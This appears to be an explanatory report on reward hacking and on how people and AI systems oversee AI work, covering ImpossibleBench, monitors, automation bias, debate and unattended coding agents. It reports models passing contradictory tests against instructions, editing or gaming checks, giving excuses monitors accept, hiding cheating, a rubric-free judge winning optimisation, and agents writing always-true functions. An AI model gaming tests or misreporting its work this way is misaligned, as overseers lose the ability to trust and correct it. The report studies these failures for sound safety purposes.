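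The researchers adapted 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 programming puzzles from another benchmark, LiveCodeBench. Each task had a "one-off" version, in which one test expected a wrong result, and a "conflicting" version, in which an extra test contradicted a correct one. For the SWE-bench tasks, the researchers confirmed that the original human patch failed the altered tests. They told the models to follow the written description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if the tests were flawed. Every pass therefore violated the instructions, and the ideal score was 0%.

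GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks. It passed 54% of the conflicting ones, and Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50%. Models committed far fewer violations on the puzzles, which involve much less code, and GPT-5 passed only 2.9% of the one-off versions. More capable models generally had higher violation rates, although newer Claude models had lower rates than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Models were more likely to pass the impossible version of a task when the original was easy, so the violations don't seem to be a last resort on hard problems.

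These rates don't apply to ordinary work, where tests seldom contradict the request and a model can usually pass by doing the job. But they show that a passing result can be worth very little when the tests are wrong, because many models will match a wrong test even after being told not to.

Zhong and colleagues also had AI monitors read records of the models' actions. The monitors caught 86% to 89% of the violations on the puzzles, but on the SWE-bench tasks Claude Sonnet 4 caught 42% to 50% and Claude Opus 4 57% to 65%. In one case a model justified its change as keeping the program compatible with older versions, and the monitor accepted this. The researchers couldn't tell whether the model had misunderstood the task or invented an excuse.

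### Reports from training and everyday use

In late 2025 NIST, the US standards agency, reported that AI companies had begun to encounter reward hacking in training, and to describe efforts to prevent it, as they used more reinforcement learning on complex tasks such as programming. Scale AI, an outside evaluator, saw related behaviour when it found models looking up benchmark answers online. Their performance fell by about 15% when Scale AI blocked a site that hosted many of the benchmarks.

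The harm can go beyond a misleading score. Booth's TIME article *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* reports that AI models had in recent months hacked a large company, interfered with government data and sent police a made-up tip about a killing, all to raise their test scores.

AI systems that revise other AI systems have the same problem. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes months of running such systems on contracts, legal compliance and code. In one, a model repeatedly rewrote the instructions of an AI judge that rated code from 1 to 5, and the system kept the version that came closest to the reference ratings. The winning version had no rubric left. Its output always counted as a 3, which happened to be closer to the human average than the original judge's scattered ratings, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92.

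In another case, agents that could do only 68% of the tasks scored 100% because they had found the answers. The system also deleted correct compliance rules to make its results match a mistaken label. A system can therefore optimise for matching human labels, just as it can for passing any other check.

It is hard to say how common this is in everyday use. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collected 3,607 public complaints about AI agents and classified 217 of them as reward hacking. Nobody has verified the complaints, an AI model classified them, and the figures don't give a rate because there is no count of all the tasks agents performed.

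### Whether the newest models still do it

The latest models from some companies cheat much less in tests. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan published in December 2026, records how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* gives 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

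The test in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) is small, with 25 scenarios and five repeats of each variant. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. But the gap between cheating rates of 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be chance, which suggests developers can do a lot about reward hacking. Even low rates matter when agents do a great deal of work. At 0.8%, an agent that met 1,000 such opportunities to cheat would do so about eight times.

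Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the AI newsletter thezvi, was less favourable about the same model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. He wrote that it seems very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which might not match what the user intended. Other users' reactions were mostly negative, though some who worked on hard mathematics and science praised it.

These impressions don't necessarily conflict with Gray Swan's 0.8%. An agent can follow the rules and still produce work that suits a grader better than a client, just as the winning sales report was overrated without any cheating. Epoch AI's results fit this explanation, since GPT-6.2 Astra did worse on Epoch's own tasks than expected from its benchmark scores. But a model could also do worse on real work for other reasons, such as poor research judgement.

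### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings of their answers. Wentworth took him to believe that checking is generally easy. In November 2026 Christiano told an audience in Toronto that he sees "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) explains the worry behind this warning. Training rewards a model for getting a high score, which is different from teaching it to help people, and models are learning to game the grading.

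*One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Wiblin, 2026) also summarises the argument that when developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. If so, a fall in detected cheating could mean that models cheat less or that they hide it better. ImpossibleBench avoids this ambiguity because any pass proves a violation, so no monitor has to catch it.

The evidence for the first part of Christiano's argument is fairly strong, since several groups have seen models pursue high scores even when this went against their instructions. The argument that this could lead to a takeover also depends on claims about how capable AI systems will become and what they will try to do. Christiano says that no quantitative model of the risk exists and any number is a subjective opinion. Gray Swan's results are some evidence that developers can reduce this kind of score-seeking,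 at least where they know to look for it.

### Checks the producer never sees

The most direct remedy is to hide the check from whoever does the work. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, models passed almost none of the impossible tasks. But they did worse on the original tasks, probably because tests often contain details that the written request leaves out. Letting models read the tests but not change them restored their normal performance. This read-only access helped most with models that had mainly edited the tests, but it didn't stop other violations.

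Gabor and colleagues found hidden tests less useful. They used the tests to detect reward hacking afterwards, but an AI judge already caught the clear cases so well that the tests added very little.

The example of the 100 drafts shows why a separate check can work. If a second judge with errors independent of the first judge's scores the winning draft, the expected score is 1.77, which is the draft's expected quality. If the two judges' errors have a correlation of 0.6, the expected second score is 1.77 + 0.6 × 1.77, or about 2.84, and the second judge misses much of the overrating.

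A hidden check also loses its value if the company keeps using it to choose between versions, even if no model ever sees it. The company would then be choosing the version that was luckiest on the check, so it needs new checks from time to time. One software team that doesn't read its own code relies on scenarios hidden from its coding agents. Economists Gans and Holden (2026) find in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* that even rare random audits can deter misconduct if agents can't destroy the evidence or learn in advance what the auditors will examine.

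Software can run hidden tests and choose audits at random, but someone still has to decide what they should look for.

### Fixed rules alongside AI judges

Wahi's solution was to take the final decision away from the AI judge. One model proposes a change and another reviews it. Fixed rules decide whether the change can go ahead, and the AI reviewer's approval can't override a rejection. The system keeps the change only if the pass rate on the cases it is working on doesn't fall. It also warns if that pass rate rises while performance on a separate, unchanging set of cases does not.

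Some of the cases are impossible to pass honestly, so a perfect score is evidence of cheating. Six rounds of rewriting a judge's rubric brought only limited improvement, and the only reliable gain came from fixing the order in which the judge had to write its answer.

Wahi reports that the rules brought the failures seen in earlier versions under control. This is one engineer's account of small test sets, mostly with a single run each, and it doesn't compare similar systems with and without the rules. The rules also cover only what someone thought to write down. They can confirm that a rubric still exists, but an AI reviewer has to judge whether a proposed rule is sensible, and it can make the same mistakes as any other AI reviewer.

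### Labels on the work that won

Fresh human labels can reveal the overrating, but people have to grade winning drafts. In the earlier example, grading 100 ordinary sales reports would show that the judge was right on average, while grading only winners would show that it overrated them by about 1.77 points. Labels on 50 winners, each from a separate set of 100 drafts, would usually measure the overrating to within about 0.2 points. The company could then subtract that amount from future winners' scores, as long as the judge, the model and the number of drafts stayed the same.

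These labels still depend on people and are expensive enough that researchers limit how many they collect. Senior engineers graded only 15 of the 54 programs that Wahi used to test the code judge. A model adjusted to match their ratings graded the other 39, so most of the measured agreement was between two AI systems.

People may also become unable to supply good labels. In BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*, Christiano predicts that large parts of AI development will soon be extremely hard for people to follow, so they will have to rely on AI systems to review other AI systems. He expects training on human feedback to break down at some point.

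### Instructing and training models to follow the intent

Clear instructions can make models much less likely to game flawed tests. In ImpossibleBench, GPT-5 passed 92% of the puzzles with conflicting tests when given looser instructions, but only 1% when told to stop and report flawed tests. For o3, another OpenAI model, the rate fell from over 85% to 33%. On the longer SWE-bench tasks, stricter instructions lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%.

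Letting models stop and flag a problem for a person helped more on those tasks. GPT-5's rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, with a fairly small loss of performance on normal tasks. Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less. This remedy depends on someone reading the flags and correcting the tests.

Developers can also train for the intended behaviour. A research summary on Sulat, a website about AI models, describes training on realistic conversations to reinforce traits such as truthfulness and humility. The trained model did better than a comparable one on 44 of 53 evaluations, which covered areas including reward hacking. Training on health conversations alone also reduced reward hacking elsewhere, so the model had learned something more general than how to pass one kind of check.

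Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI changed how it grades models during reinforcement learning. In a simulation with more than 54,000 coding tasks, the model received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also changed other parts of the training, so the new grading may not account for all of the improvement.

Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, rewards a model for how it reaches an answer. Its researchers gave models mathematics problems along with a file of answers, and told them not to open the file. After ordinary training, the models looked at the answers almost every time. The researchers then penalised looking at the answers during training, using a probe, a small model that detects signs of particular concepts in a larger model's internal activity. According to Booth, Goodfire says the technique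 sharply reduces cheating, but has tried it only on models about 1/300th the size of leading ones. The probe is also a check, so training against it could teach a model to cheat in ways the probe doesn't detect.

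## Human reviewers, alone and with AI help

Most of the remedies so far need a person to label winning drafts, decide what a hidden test should cover or respond to what a model flags. They succeed only if that person notices bad work. People often don't, and an AI system's suggestion can make them worse at noticing it.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestions and discount evidence against them. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) divides the resulting errors into errors of commission, where a person follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, where a person misses a problem because the system didn't flag it.

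Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, measured errors of commission by people using a chatbot. They gave 359 people seven puzzles designed so that the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. In the best-known such puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people answer 10. About a third of the participants worked alone. The rest could consult GPT-4o, which the researchers had secretly instructed to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation.

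People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was set to give correct answers and 31.5% when it was set to give wrong ones. They consulted it on just over half the puzzles, and when they did, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. Access to the chatbot raised people's average confidence from 65% to 77%, even though about half of its answers were wrong.

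Some people who followed the wrong advice would have chosen the tempting answer anyway, so the drop from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm. But the rates at which people followed the advice show how poorly they filtered it. Imagine that people reviewed 1,000 answers from a system that is right 95% of the time, and rejected correct and wrong answers at the same rates as in the experiment. They would reject about 69 of the 950 correct answers and only 10 of the 50 wrong ones. People would probably reject fewer answers from a system they knew to be reliable, but they could then catch fewer of its mistakes too.

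In a second experiment, Shaw and Nave set a 30-second time limit, which lowered accuracy whether the chatbot was right or wrong. In a third, they paid people for correct answers and told them after each puzzle how they had done. This improved performance, but wrong advice still made people less accurate.

Wrong AI suggestions can mislead experts too. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. A real product would probably be wrong much less often than 12 times in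 40, so these figures don't measure how often doctors are misled in practice.

Other studies found much smaller effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. They switched from a correct judgement to a wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%), and from a wrong judgement to a correct one in 29. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public and found that both groups rejected correct AI advice more often than they followed incorrect advice.

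In both studies, people gave their own answer before they saw the advice, which may explain the lower rates. According to *Trusting the Tool*, asking people to decide first reduces over-reliance. But the reviewer then has to do at least a rough version of the work, which removes much of the saving from delegating it.

Everyday use may also differ from experiments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial of a chatbot that helps patients move from a general doctor to a specialist. The trial found no detectable difference between the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's assessments and those of doctors who didn't. This suggests the doctors weren't copying the chatbot, but it doesn't show whether they would have noticed its mistakes.

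### The errors that reviewers miss

A reviewer's success depends heavily on the kind of error. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. On each screen, participants saw a table and a figure supposedly extracted by an AI system, and judged whether the figure was correct. The researchers had chosen the figures and planted the errors themselves.

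People caught 82% of errors such as two confused digits, and about 77% of figures that came from the wrong year or category. Although the rules for what counts were at the bottom of every screen, people caught only 31% of the errors they had to understand those rules to spot, such as a figure that didn't cover the whole company.

The Leeds report contained this third kind of error, since its figures were correct but didn't mean what the reader took them to mean.

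Beck and colleagues offered half the participants a bonus for being among the most accurate tenth. The bonus had no clear effect, perhaps because it was small or because people were already trying. People who were sceptical of AI were more accurate than those who liked it. When people had to type in the correct value after rejecting a figure, they rejected fewer figures, both wrong and right, and their overall accuracy hardly changed. A company that requires a written explanation for every rejection, but none for an approval, should expect more approvals.

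### Falling vigilance and the cost of checking

Checking can become harder as AI systems improve. An essay in Social Europe imagines an editor who reads AI-written summaries all day and, after a month without finding a mistake, keeps reading but no longer expects to find one. Psychologists explain this by limited attention. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a review by Parasuraman and Manzey which found that people skip independent checks especially often when they have a lot else to think about.

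Catching each mistake also takes more time as mistakes become rarer. Suppose one summary in 1,000 contains a serious error and an editor spends two minutes checking each summary. She reads for about 33 hours per error, and if she catches 60% of the errors, she spends about 56 hours per catch. If the AI system improves and makes a tenth as many errors, she spends about 560 hours per catch, even if she stays just as attentive. That may still be worthwhile for a false report of someone's death, but probably not for a misspelled street name.

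A company can test its reviewers' vigilance the same way it tests an AI judge's accuracy, by including work with known errors among the items to review and counting how many of the errors they catch. This also gives reviewers a reason to expect errors.

Checking work is a different task from producing it. Someone who compiles a sales report by phoning every shop will probably hear if building work has affected sales in Leeds. A reviewer who has made none of those calls can't tell from the report which ones mattered, and has to repeat part of the research to find out.

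Reviewers also have trouble knowing when to stop. A writer can stop when the report covers what the client asked for, but a reviewer who has found three errors doesn't know whether there is a fourth. Two reviewers can roughly estimate how many errors remain, using a method biologists use to count animals. If one reviewer finds ten errors and another finds eight, and four of these are the same, the second reviewer found 40% of the first one's errors. If she also found 40% of all the errors, there are about 20 in total. Together they have found 14, so about six remain. This assumes that the reviewers work independently and that all errors are equally easy to find. The estimate will be too low if some errors are hard for both reviewers to find, and it leaves out any that neither could have known about.

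In the Social Europe essay, a grant writer reports going from three to five versions of a proposal to more than a hundred with an AI assistant, and spending most of the time verifying them. The essay also cites a poll of more than 2,000 American workers, in which 57% of managers said they had had to fix or redo a colleague's work because it relied too heavily on AI. Neither the essay nor the poll measured hours, so they show that checking takes time but not whether it takes as much time as AI saves.

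When experts find checking too tedious, someone else may end up doing it. Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues (2026), in *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*, followed a university team for 12 weeks as it built a chatbot to advise lecturers on teaching. The team asked teaching experts to rate the chatbot's conversations, which meant reading each one in full, deciding which criteria applied, and giving a score and a justification. This soon proved too tedious, so the developers took over because they were easier to reach, though they said they were not experts in teaching. A report on such a project could truthfully say that people had evaluated the chatbot, even though they weren't the experts the team had wanted.

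### An invented case and a false report of a shooting

In April 2026 Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading Wall Street law firm, apologised to a judge for AI-generated errors in a court filing. According to Legal Cheek's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises after AI hallucinations appear in court document* (2026), the filing misquoted the US Bankruptcy Code, misdescribed legal authorities and cited a case that did not exist. Opposing lawyers at Boies Schiller Flexner found the errors.

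The firm had rules meant to prevent this. CNA's *Sullivan & Cromwell law firm apologizes for AI 'hallucinations' in court filing* reports that the firm told the judge its AI policies had not been followed, and that a second review had also missed the false citations. Whether a case exists is one of the easiest things to check in a legal document, since a person or a script can look it up in a legal database, but the firm did not carry out the check properly. Deciding whether a real case supports the argument takes a lawyer's judgement, and lawyers could have more time for that if software checked that the cases exist.

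In the other case, from September 2023, the Norwegian newspaper VG published an AI-written text saying that someone had shot the footballer Erling Haaland, a claim that should have alarmed any reader. Basic Thinking (2023), a German technology site, reported that Haaland had posed as a Viking for the photographer David Yarrow, and that the AI system had mistaken the photo shoot for a shooting. VG corrected the text quickly, but the false news had already spread on social media. VG's sports editor, Frode Buanes, apologised and said that people easily become less vigilant when tools work so well.

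Buanes also said that people still had to supervise AI, in line with VG's guidelines. In 2024 a VG engineer told a conference that a journalist always reviews the paper's AI-written summaries, as the news publishers' association WAN-IFRA reported. The Social Europe essay describes the same practice at other newspapers. NRK, Norway's public broadcaster, tells its journalists to check summaries "line by line", according to the Reuters Institute's *How Norway’s public broadcaster uses AI-generated summaries to reach younger audiences*. This works for summaries because the journalist can compare them with the full article, which takes only minutes to read. But people don't always follow such rules, as Sullivan & Cromwell's experience shows.

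### When people have no settled opinion

The reviewer errors described so far were on questions with a right answer. For many kinds of work, experts disagree about what the right answer is. The maintainers in METR's study accepted only 68% of human patches that their own projects had already merged, and the experts in GDPval agreed with each other 71% of the time. Human labels this unreliable may seem an odd standard for machines.

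Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) go further in *Position* and argue that some human labels don't express a preference at all. Survey researchers have long known that people will answer questions on which they have no opinion, and may answer differently a few months later. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for this in two collections of human ratings of the kind developers use to train AI models. One person had rated the same exchange, in which a user says "Hello" and a chatbot offers to help, three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100.

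They examined 44 cases in which a person's ratings of identical content differed by at least 15 points. In 25 of them, the content gave no real basis for a preference. In 14, people seemed to have formed their opinions on the spot, depending on what they noticed. For example, one rater gave a chatbot's neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 one time and 54 another, perhaps because it seemed balanced one time and evasive the other.

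These errors don't simply average out. In the second collection, where people rated how harmful requests were, the less consistent raters gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average. Leaving out the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. Ghafouri and colleagues don't know whether leaving out these raters would produce better AI models.

The argument has limits, most of which they acknowledge. The 44 cases were chosen because they were inconsistent, so they don't show how common the problem is. People probably do have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better than another. A client is also in a different position from a paid rater, who may make up a preference to fill in a form. The head of the furniture chain has a decision to make by Friday, so when she calls a report useful, she means that it helps her make that decision, though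 she may be mistaken.

A consistent rater may still be measuring something other than what was intended. One person may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Each could give the same scores every time, so repeating the question would not reveal the difference, but asking them to explain their scores might.

### Whether a machine could beat a single expert

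If experts' labels contain a lot of chance variation, a machine that predicts the average expert could be more accurate than any one of them. Suppose a piece of work has a true quality *T* on a scale of 100. One expert's score and the machine's score are

expert = *T* + *B* + *E*

machine = *T* + *B* + *M*

*B* is a mistake that all the experts share, *E* is an individual expert's own error, and *M* is the machine's error in predicting the experts' average. If these errors are independent and average to zero, the machine is more accurate than an individual expert whenever *M* is typically smaller than *E*.

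For example, suppose the standard deviations of *B*, *E* and *M* are 8, 10 and 6 points. An expert's total error is then √(64 + 100), or 12.8 points, and the machine's is √(64 + 36), or 10. Averaging several experts also reduces *E*, and about three would match the machine. On these figures, a company that can afford only one reviewer would do better with the machine.

Whether such machines exist depends on the work. By the earlier estimate, the 2025 GDPval grader was still less accurate than one expert. But a better grader could in principle surpass the expert's accuracy, and for routine work this may happen soon.

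Even a perfect prediction of the experts' average would include their shared error *B*, which could come from something none of them knew about, such as the building work in Leeds. A single expert can get information that isn't in the labels, for example by phoning the shop. An AI agent could make the call too, but it would then be investigating rather than just predicting what experts would say.

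Predicting readers' average score can also be the wrong goal. If half the readers want a one-page answer and half want full tables, a machine that predicts their average score may favour a ten-page compromise that suits nobody. A machine also can't take responsibility for its assessment, whereas American lawyers must take responsibility for what they file in court. Some laws require human oversight however accurate the machine is.

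### AI critics

The errors in Sullivan & Cromwell's filing came to light because someone had a reason to look for them. An AI critic is a model that looks for possible flaws in a piece of work and points them out to a reviewer, who decides whether they are real. The approach relies on flaws usually being easier to confirm than to find.

An early example was CriticGPT, described in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., OpenAI, 2024). Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, then wrote the comments a good reviewer would have made. People compared other critiques of the code with these comments, and the researchers trained the model to write the kind people preferred. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. The model also caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code.

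But the critic sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with it caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones, so the human reviewers mainly helped by throwing out false alarms. The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless", and it found hundreds of errors.

Later critics are much stronger. Claude Mythos 5 missed only one of 21 known logic bugs when researchers gave it the rules. But much of the work in the Remote Labor Index was still unacceptable to clients after an AI critic reviewed it, so the main problem is the flaws that critics don't raise.

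A critic can itself cause automation bias. A reviewer who sees five flagged lines may skip the rest, which is an error of omission. *Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations can increase over-reliance, and reduce it only when checking the AI's output is easy compared with doing the task alone. For example, a reviewer can easily check a warning that a function is unsafe if the critic supplies an input that crashes the program. Without such evidence, the reviewer has to trust the warning or start from scratch.

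### Debate between AI systems

Someone also has to catch a critic's own mistakes. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed in *AI safety via debate* that a second AI system should do this. A debate works as follows:

1. A judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, asks a question.
2. Two AI systems each defend a different answer.
3. They take turns to make short statements, and each can attack what the other has said.
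4. The judge picks a winner, and training rewards the winner at the loser's expense.

The hope is that lying is harder than exposing a lie. In a debate, one system might cite a 15% fall in takings as evidence that the Leeds shop is failing. The other could reply that the shop was closed for 21 days for building work and produce the builder's invoice. The head of the company would only have to read the invoice, without having thought of building work herself.

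Debate might work even when the judge could never follow the full argument, for a reason that chess illustrates. To prove that a position is winning, you would have to check every reply to every move. But if two perfect players play the position out, you only need to see who wins that one game. Similarly, a debate follows a single line of argument, which an opponent chooses to expose the argument's weakest point. Irving and colleagues showed that, with perfect debaters, a judge with limited time could settle any question in a class called PSPACE, which includes all of NP and, most computer scientists believe, much more. Without a debate, the same judge could only check the evidence for answers to NP questions.

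They also tried a small version with handwritten digits, in which the judge was a program that saw only six pixels of each image. The judge identified 59.4% of the digits when the pixels were random, and 88.9% when an honest system and a dishonest one took turns choosing them.

Most later experiments have used reading comprehension. The debaters can see a long story and the judge can't, which imitates a gap in knowledge. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023) used human debaters. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% of the time after hearing from a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) used AI debaters that could show the judge verified quotations. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help, and AI judges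 were right 76% of the time, compared with 48%.

The advantage is less clear when the judge has the same information as the debaters. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that debate beat a single adviser on every kind of task they tried. But compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate clearly helped only when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see, and the results were mixed on mathematics, logic and similar questions. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that short debates didn't help people with hard reading questions.

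Debate can also fail when a false argument is too complicated. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Christiano described how a dishonest debater can build an argument from many plausible steps, one of which must be wrong. If the honest debater can't find that step, the judge sees an argument that nobody has refuted. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed rules under which the honest side can win without finding the flaw, but their proof assumes that the honest argument doesn't depend on tiny differences in probability.

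A simpler failure occurs when both debaters lack the same fact. If neither system has information about the building work, neither will mention it, just as TiCoder can't generate a question about a point on which all its candidate programs agree. Nearly all of these experiments also used questions with known answers. Whether a floor plan or a market analysis is good enough for a client is a vaguer question, and few experiments have tested whether debate helps answer it.

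### Critique within teams of agents

Companies now often have several AI agents work together and review one another's output. This resembles debate, except that the agents share a task and none of them gains by proving another wrong.

Srinivasan and colleagues (November 2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, studied why teams of AI agents can behave less safely than a single agent. On software and consulting tasks, they traced much of the difference to diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists also observe in groups of people. Agents in a team did less checking and were more likely to ignore a problem they found or leave it to others. Neither criticising each other's work nor a group chat reliably helped.

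Making a particular agent responsible for safety did help, and so did having the coordinating agent publish a written safety specification. The study measured safety, so it doesn't show whether these changes would also make a team's work more useful to a client. A second reviewer, human or AI, adds very little if they assume the first has already looked up the citations.

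## Overseeing systems that run unattended

An unattended system might merge code, refund customers or order stock overnight. Its outputs take effect before any person has looked at them, so a reviewer can't send back a mistake in time, as they could with a sales report that nobody has acted on yet.

Suppose the furniture chain lets an AI system order stock for each shop, and staff see the results only in the monthly accounts. Sales in Leeds fall, and the system, which has no information about the building work, orders fewer sofas for that shop. With fewer sofas in stock, the shop sells less the next month, which seems to confirm that demand is weak. A person who read the first order might have asked why it was so small.

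Errors can also accumulate in software. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) describes how coding agents used to add misunderstandings, syntax errors and incompatible parts to a program until it collapsed. After an October 2024 update to Claude 3.5, long runs began to improve programs instead.

A simple model shows how both can happen. Suppose each change to a program adds *a* new faults on average. Checks remove a share *b* of the existing faults before the next change. Existing faults also lead to new ones at a rate *c*, for example because an agent copies a faulty pattern. If the program has *F* faults now, after the next change it has

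*F* + *a* + *cF* − *bF*

When *b* is larger than *c*, the number of faults settles at *a* / (*b* − *c*), which is 10 for *a* = 0.2, *b* = 3% and *c* = 1%. If the checks remove only 0.5% of faults after each change, the number keeps growing, and a program that started with none has about 440 after 500 changes. Better models and better checks can both stop this growth. But *b* is zero for faults that no check can detect, so those accumulate however well the checks find the others.

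Some actions also can't be undone. The company can cancel an order for sofas, but it can't take back an email or a lease it has given up.

The purpose may also change while the system runs. Willison (2026) quotes an example from Daniel Stenberg, who leads development of curl, a widely used program for transferring data. AI agents spent just over three weeks converting curl to another programming language. In that time, developers fixed just over 200 bugs in the original, and none of the converted versions has those fixes. An agent could have copied its starting point perfectly and still delivered an out-of-date program.

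### A team that doesn't read its code

StrongDM sells software that controls which employees can use which systems. In July 2025 its co-founder Justin McCarthy started a team there with two engineers, Jay Taylor and Navan Chauhan. Under the team's rules, people must not write or review code. This is probably the most thorough attempt at full automation whose methods are public.

The agents made little progress until the team added tests, and then the agents began to take shortcuts. One was to write a function that always returns "true", which passes any test that only covers cases where "true" is the correct answer. In software that controls access, a function like that could let everyone in.

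The team then turned to scenarios, which describe how a user would get through a whole task. For example, a new employee in the finance department might ask for access to the department's spreadsheets and get it, without also getting access to everyone's salary. The team often keeps scenarios outside the code, so that agents can't rewrite them or tailor the program to them. McCarthy compares this to how AI developers hold back some data from training so they can test a model on it.

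A scenario can go differently each time, partly because much of the team's software contains AI itself. The team therefore runs the scenarios many times, uses an AI model to judge the results, and calculates a score it calls satisfaction:

satisfaction = runs that probably satisfied the user / all runs observed

Suppose 50 scenarios run 20 times each, and the judge passes 940 of the 1,000 runs, for a score of 94%. Every scenario might fail occasionally, or 47 might always pass and three always fail. If one of those three is about removing a dismissed employee's access, 94% is a very bad result. The company would have to look at each scenario's results separately to find this out, and someone would have to decide which scenarios must never fail.

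Testing access software also requires services for it to connect to. The team had agents build working imitations of six such services, including Slack, Google Drive and Okta, which manages logins. The agents worked from each service's public documentation (Willison, 2026, *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*). Taylor's main technique was to require that existing programs for connecting to the real service also work with the imitation. The team can run thousands of scenarios an hour against the imitations and try failures that would be dangerous on the real services.

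Simon Willison, a programmer who saw a demonstration in October 2025, was impressed but called security software "the last thing you would expect" a team to build from unreviewed AI code. He also doubted the economics. McCarthy recommends spending at least $1,000 a day per engineer on AI, or about $20,000 a month.

Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) objects that when the same kind of AI writes the code, builds the imitation services and judges the results, it may make the same mistake in all three. The article also asks who is responsible when an error no person saw causes harm, and predicts that people who stop reading code will lose the ability to find out what went wrong.

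Hiding the scenarios makes them harder to game, but it doesn't show whether the judge is accurate. Showing that would require comparing the satisfaction score with real users' own ratings, and McCarthy's announcement includes no such comparison. Without one, a score of 94% shows only how often an AI model predicts that users will be satisfied.

### What the StrongDM team still decides

People still have a good deal to do under the rules against writing and reviewing code. StrongDM describes human effort as "reserved for intent specification and systems-level correction". People decide what the software is for, which scenarios it must handle and which limits it must stay within. StrongDM's *The Principles* says validation should come as close as possible to real customers, connected services and economics, and suggests customer interviews and surveys as inputs.

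The team has automated each individual check, and perhaps some of the calibration, but people still choose the standard. An access system that follows every scenario could still fail a customer whose needs no scenario covers.

A member of the team gives more detail in *How to Build Your Own Software Factory* (2026), which advises starting with one narrow, tedious kind of task, such as updating a library. Routine changes can go through automatically, while risky ones wait for a person. Each job can end in one of four ways:

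- The agent delivers a change, with evidence that it works.
- It makes no change, for example because it can't reproduce the bug.
- It asks a person for clarification.
- It reports a technical failure, and the job runs again later.

The option to do nothing matters because an agent required to fix a nonexistent bug may invent one and fix that. The evidence for a repair includes a run that fails before the change and one that passes after it, so a person can see what the repair achieved without reading every line.

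The essay also lists ways this can go wrong. Agents may learn to satisfy the checks rather than the user, the imitation services may gradually diverge from the real ones, and changes may pile up in a review queue that nobody really reads. Comparing the imitations with the real services from time to time would help with the second problem, but the others need someone to find out what users actually got.

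### An existing program as the standard

The 2026 conversion of Bun, a popular set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs, started with a much clearer standard. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, had written it in Zig, a language in which programmers release memory by hand, and mistakes in doing this had caused many crashes. A Rust compiler rejects many such mistakes. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes how copies of Claude converted about 535,000 lines to Rust in 11 days, at a cost of about $165,000. (Anthropic, which makes Claude, owns Bun.)

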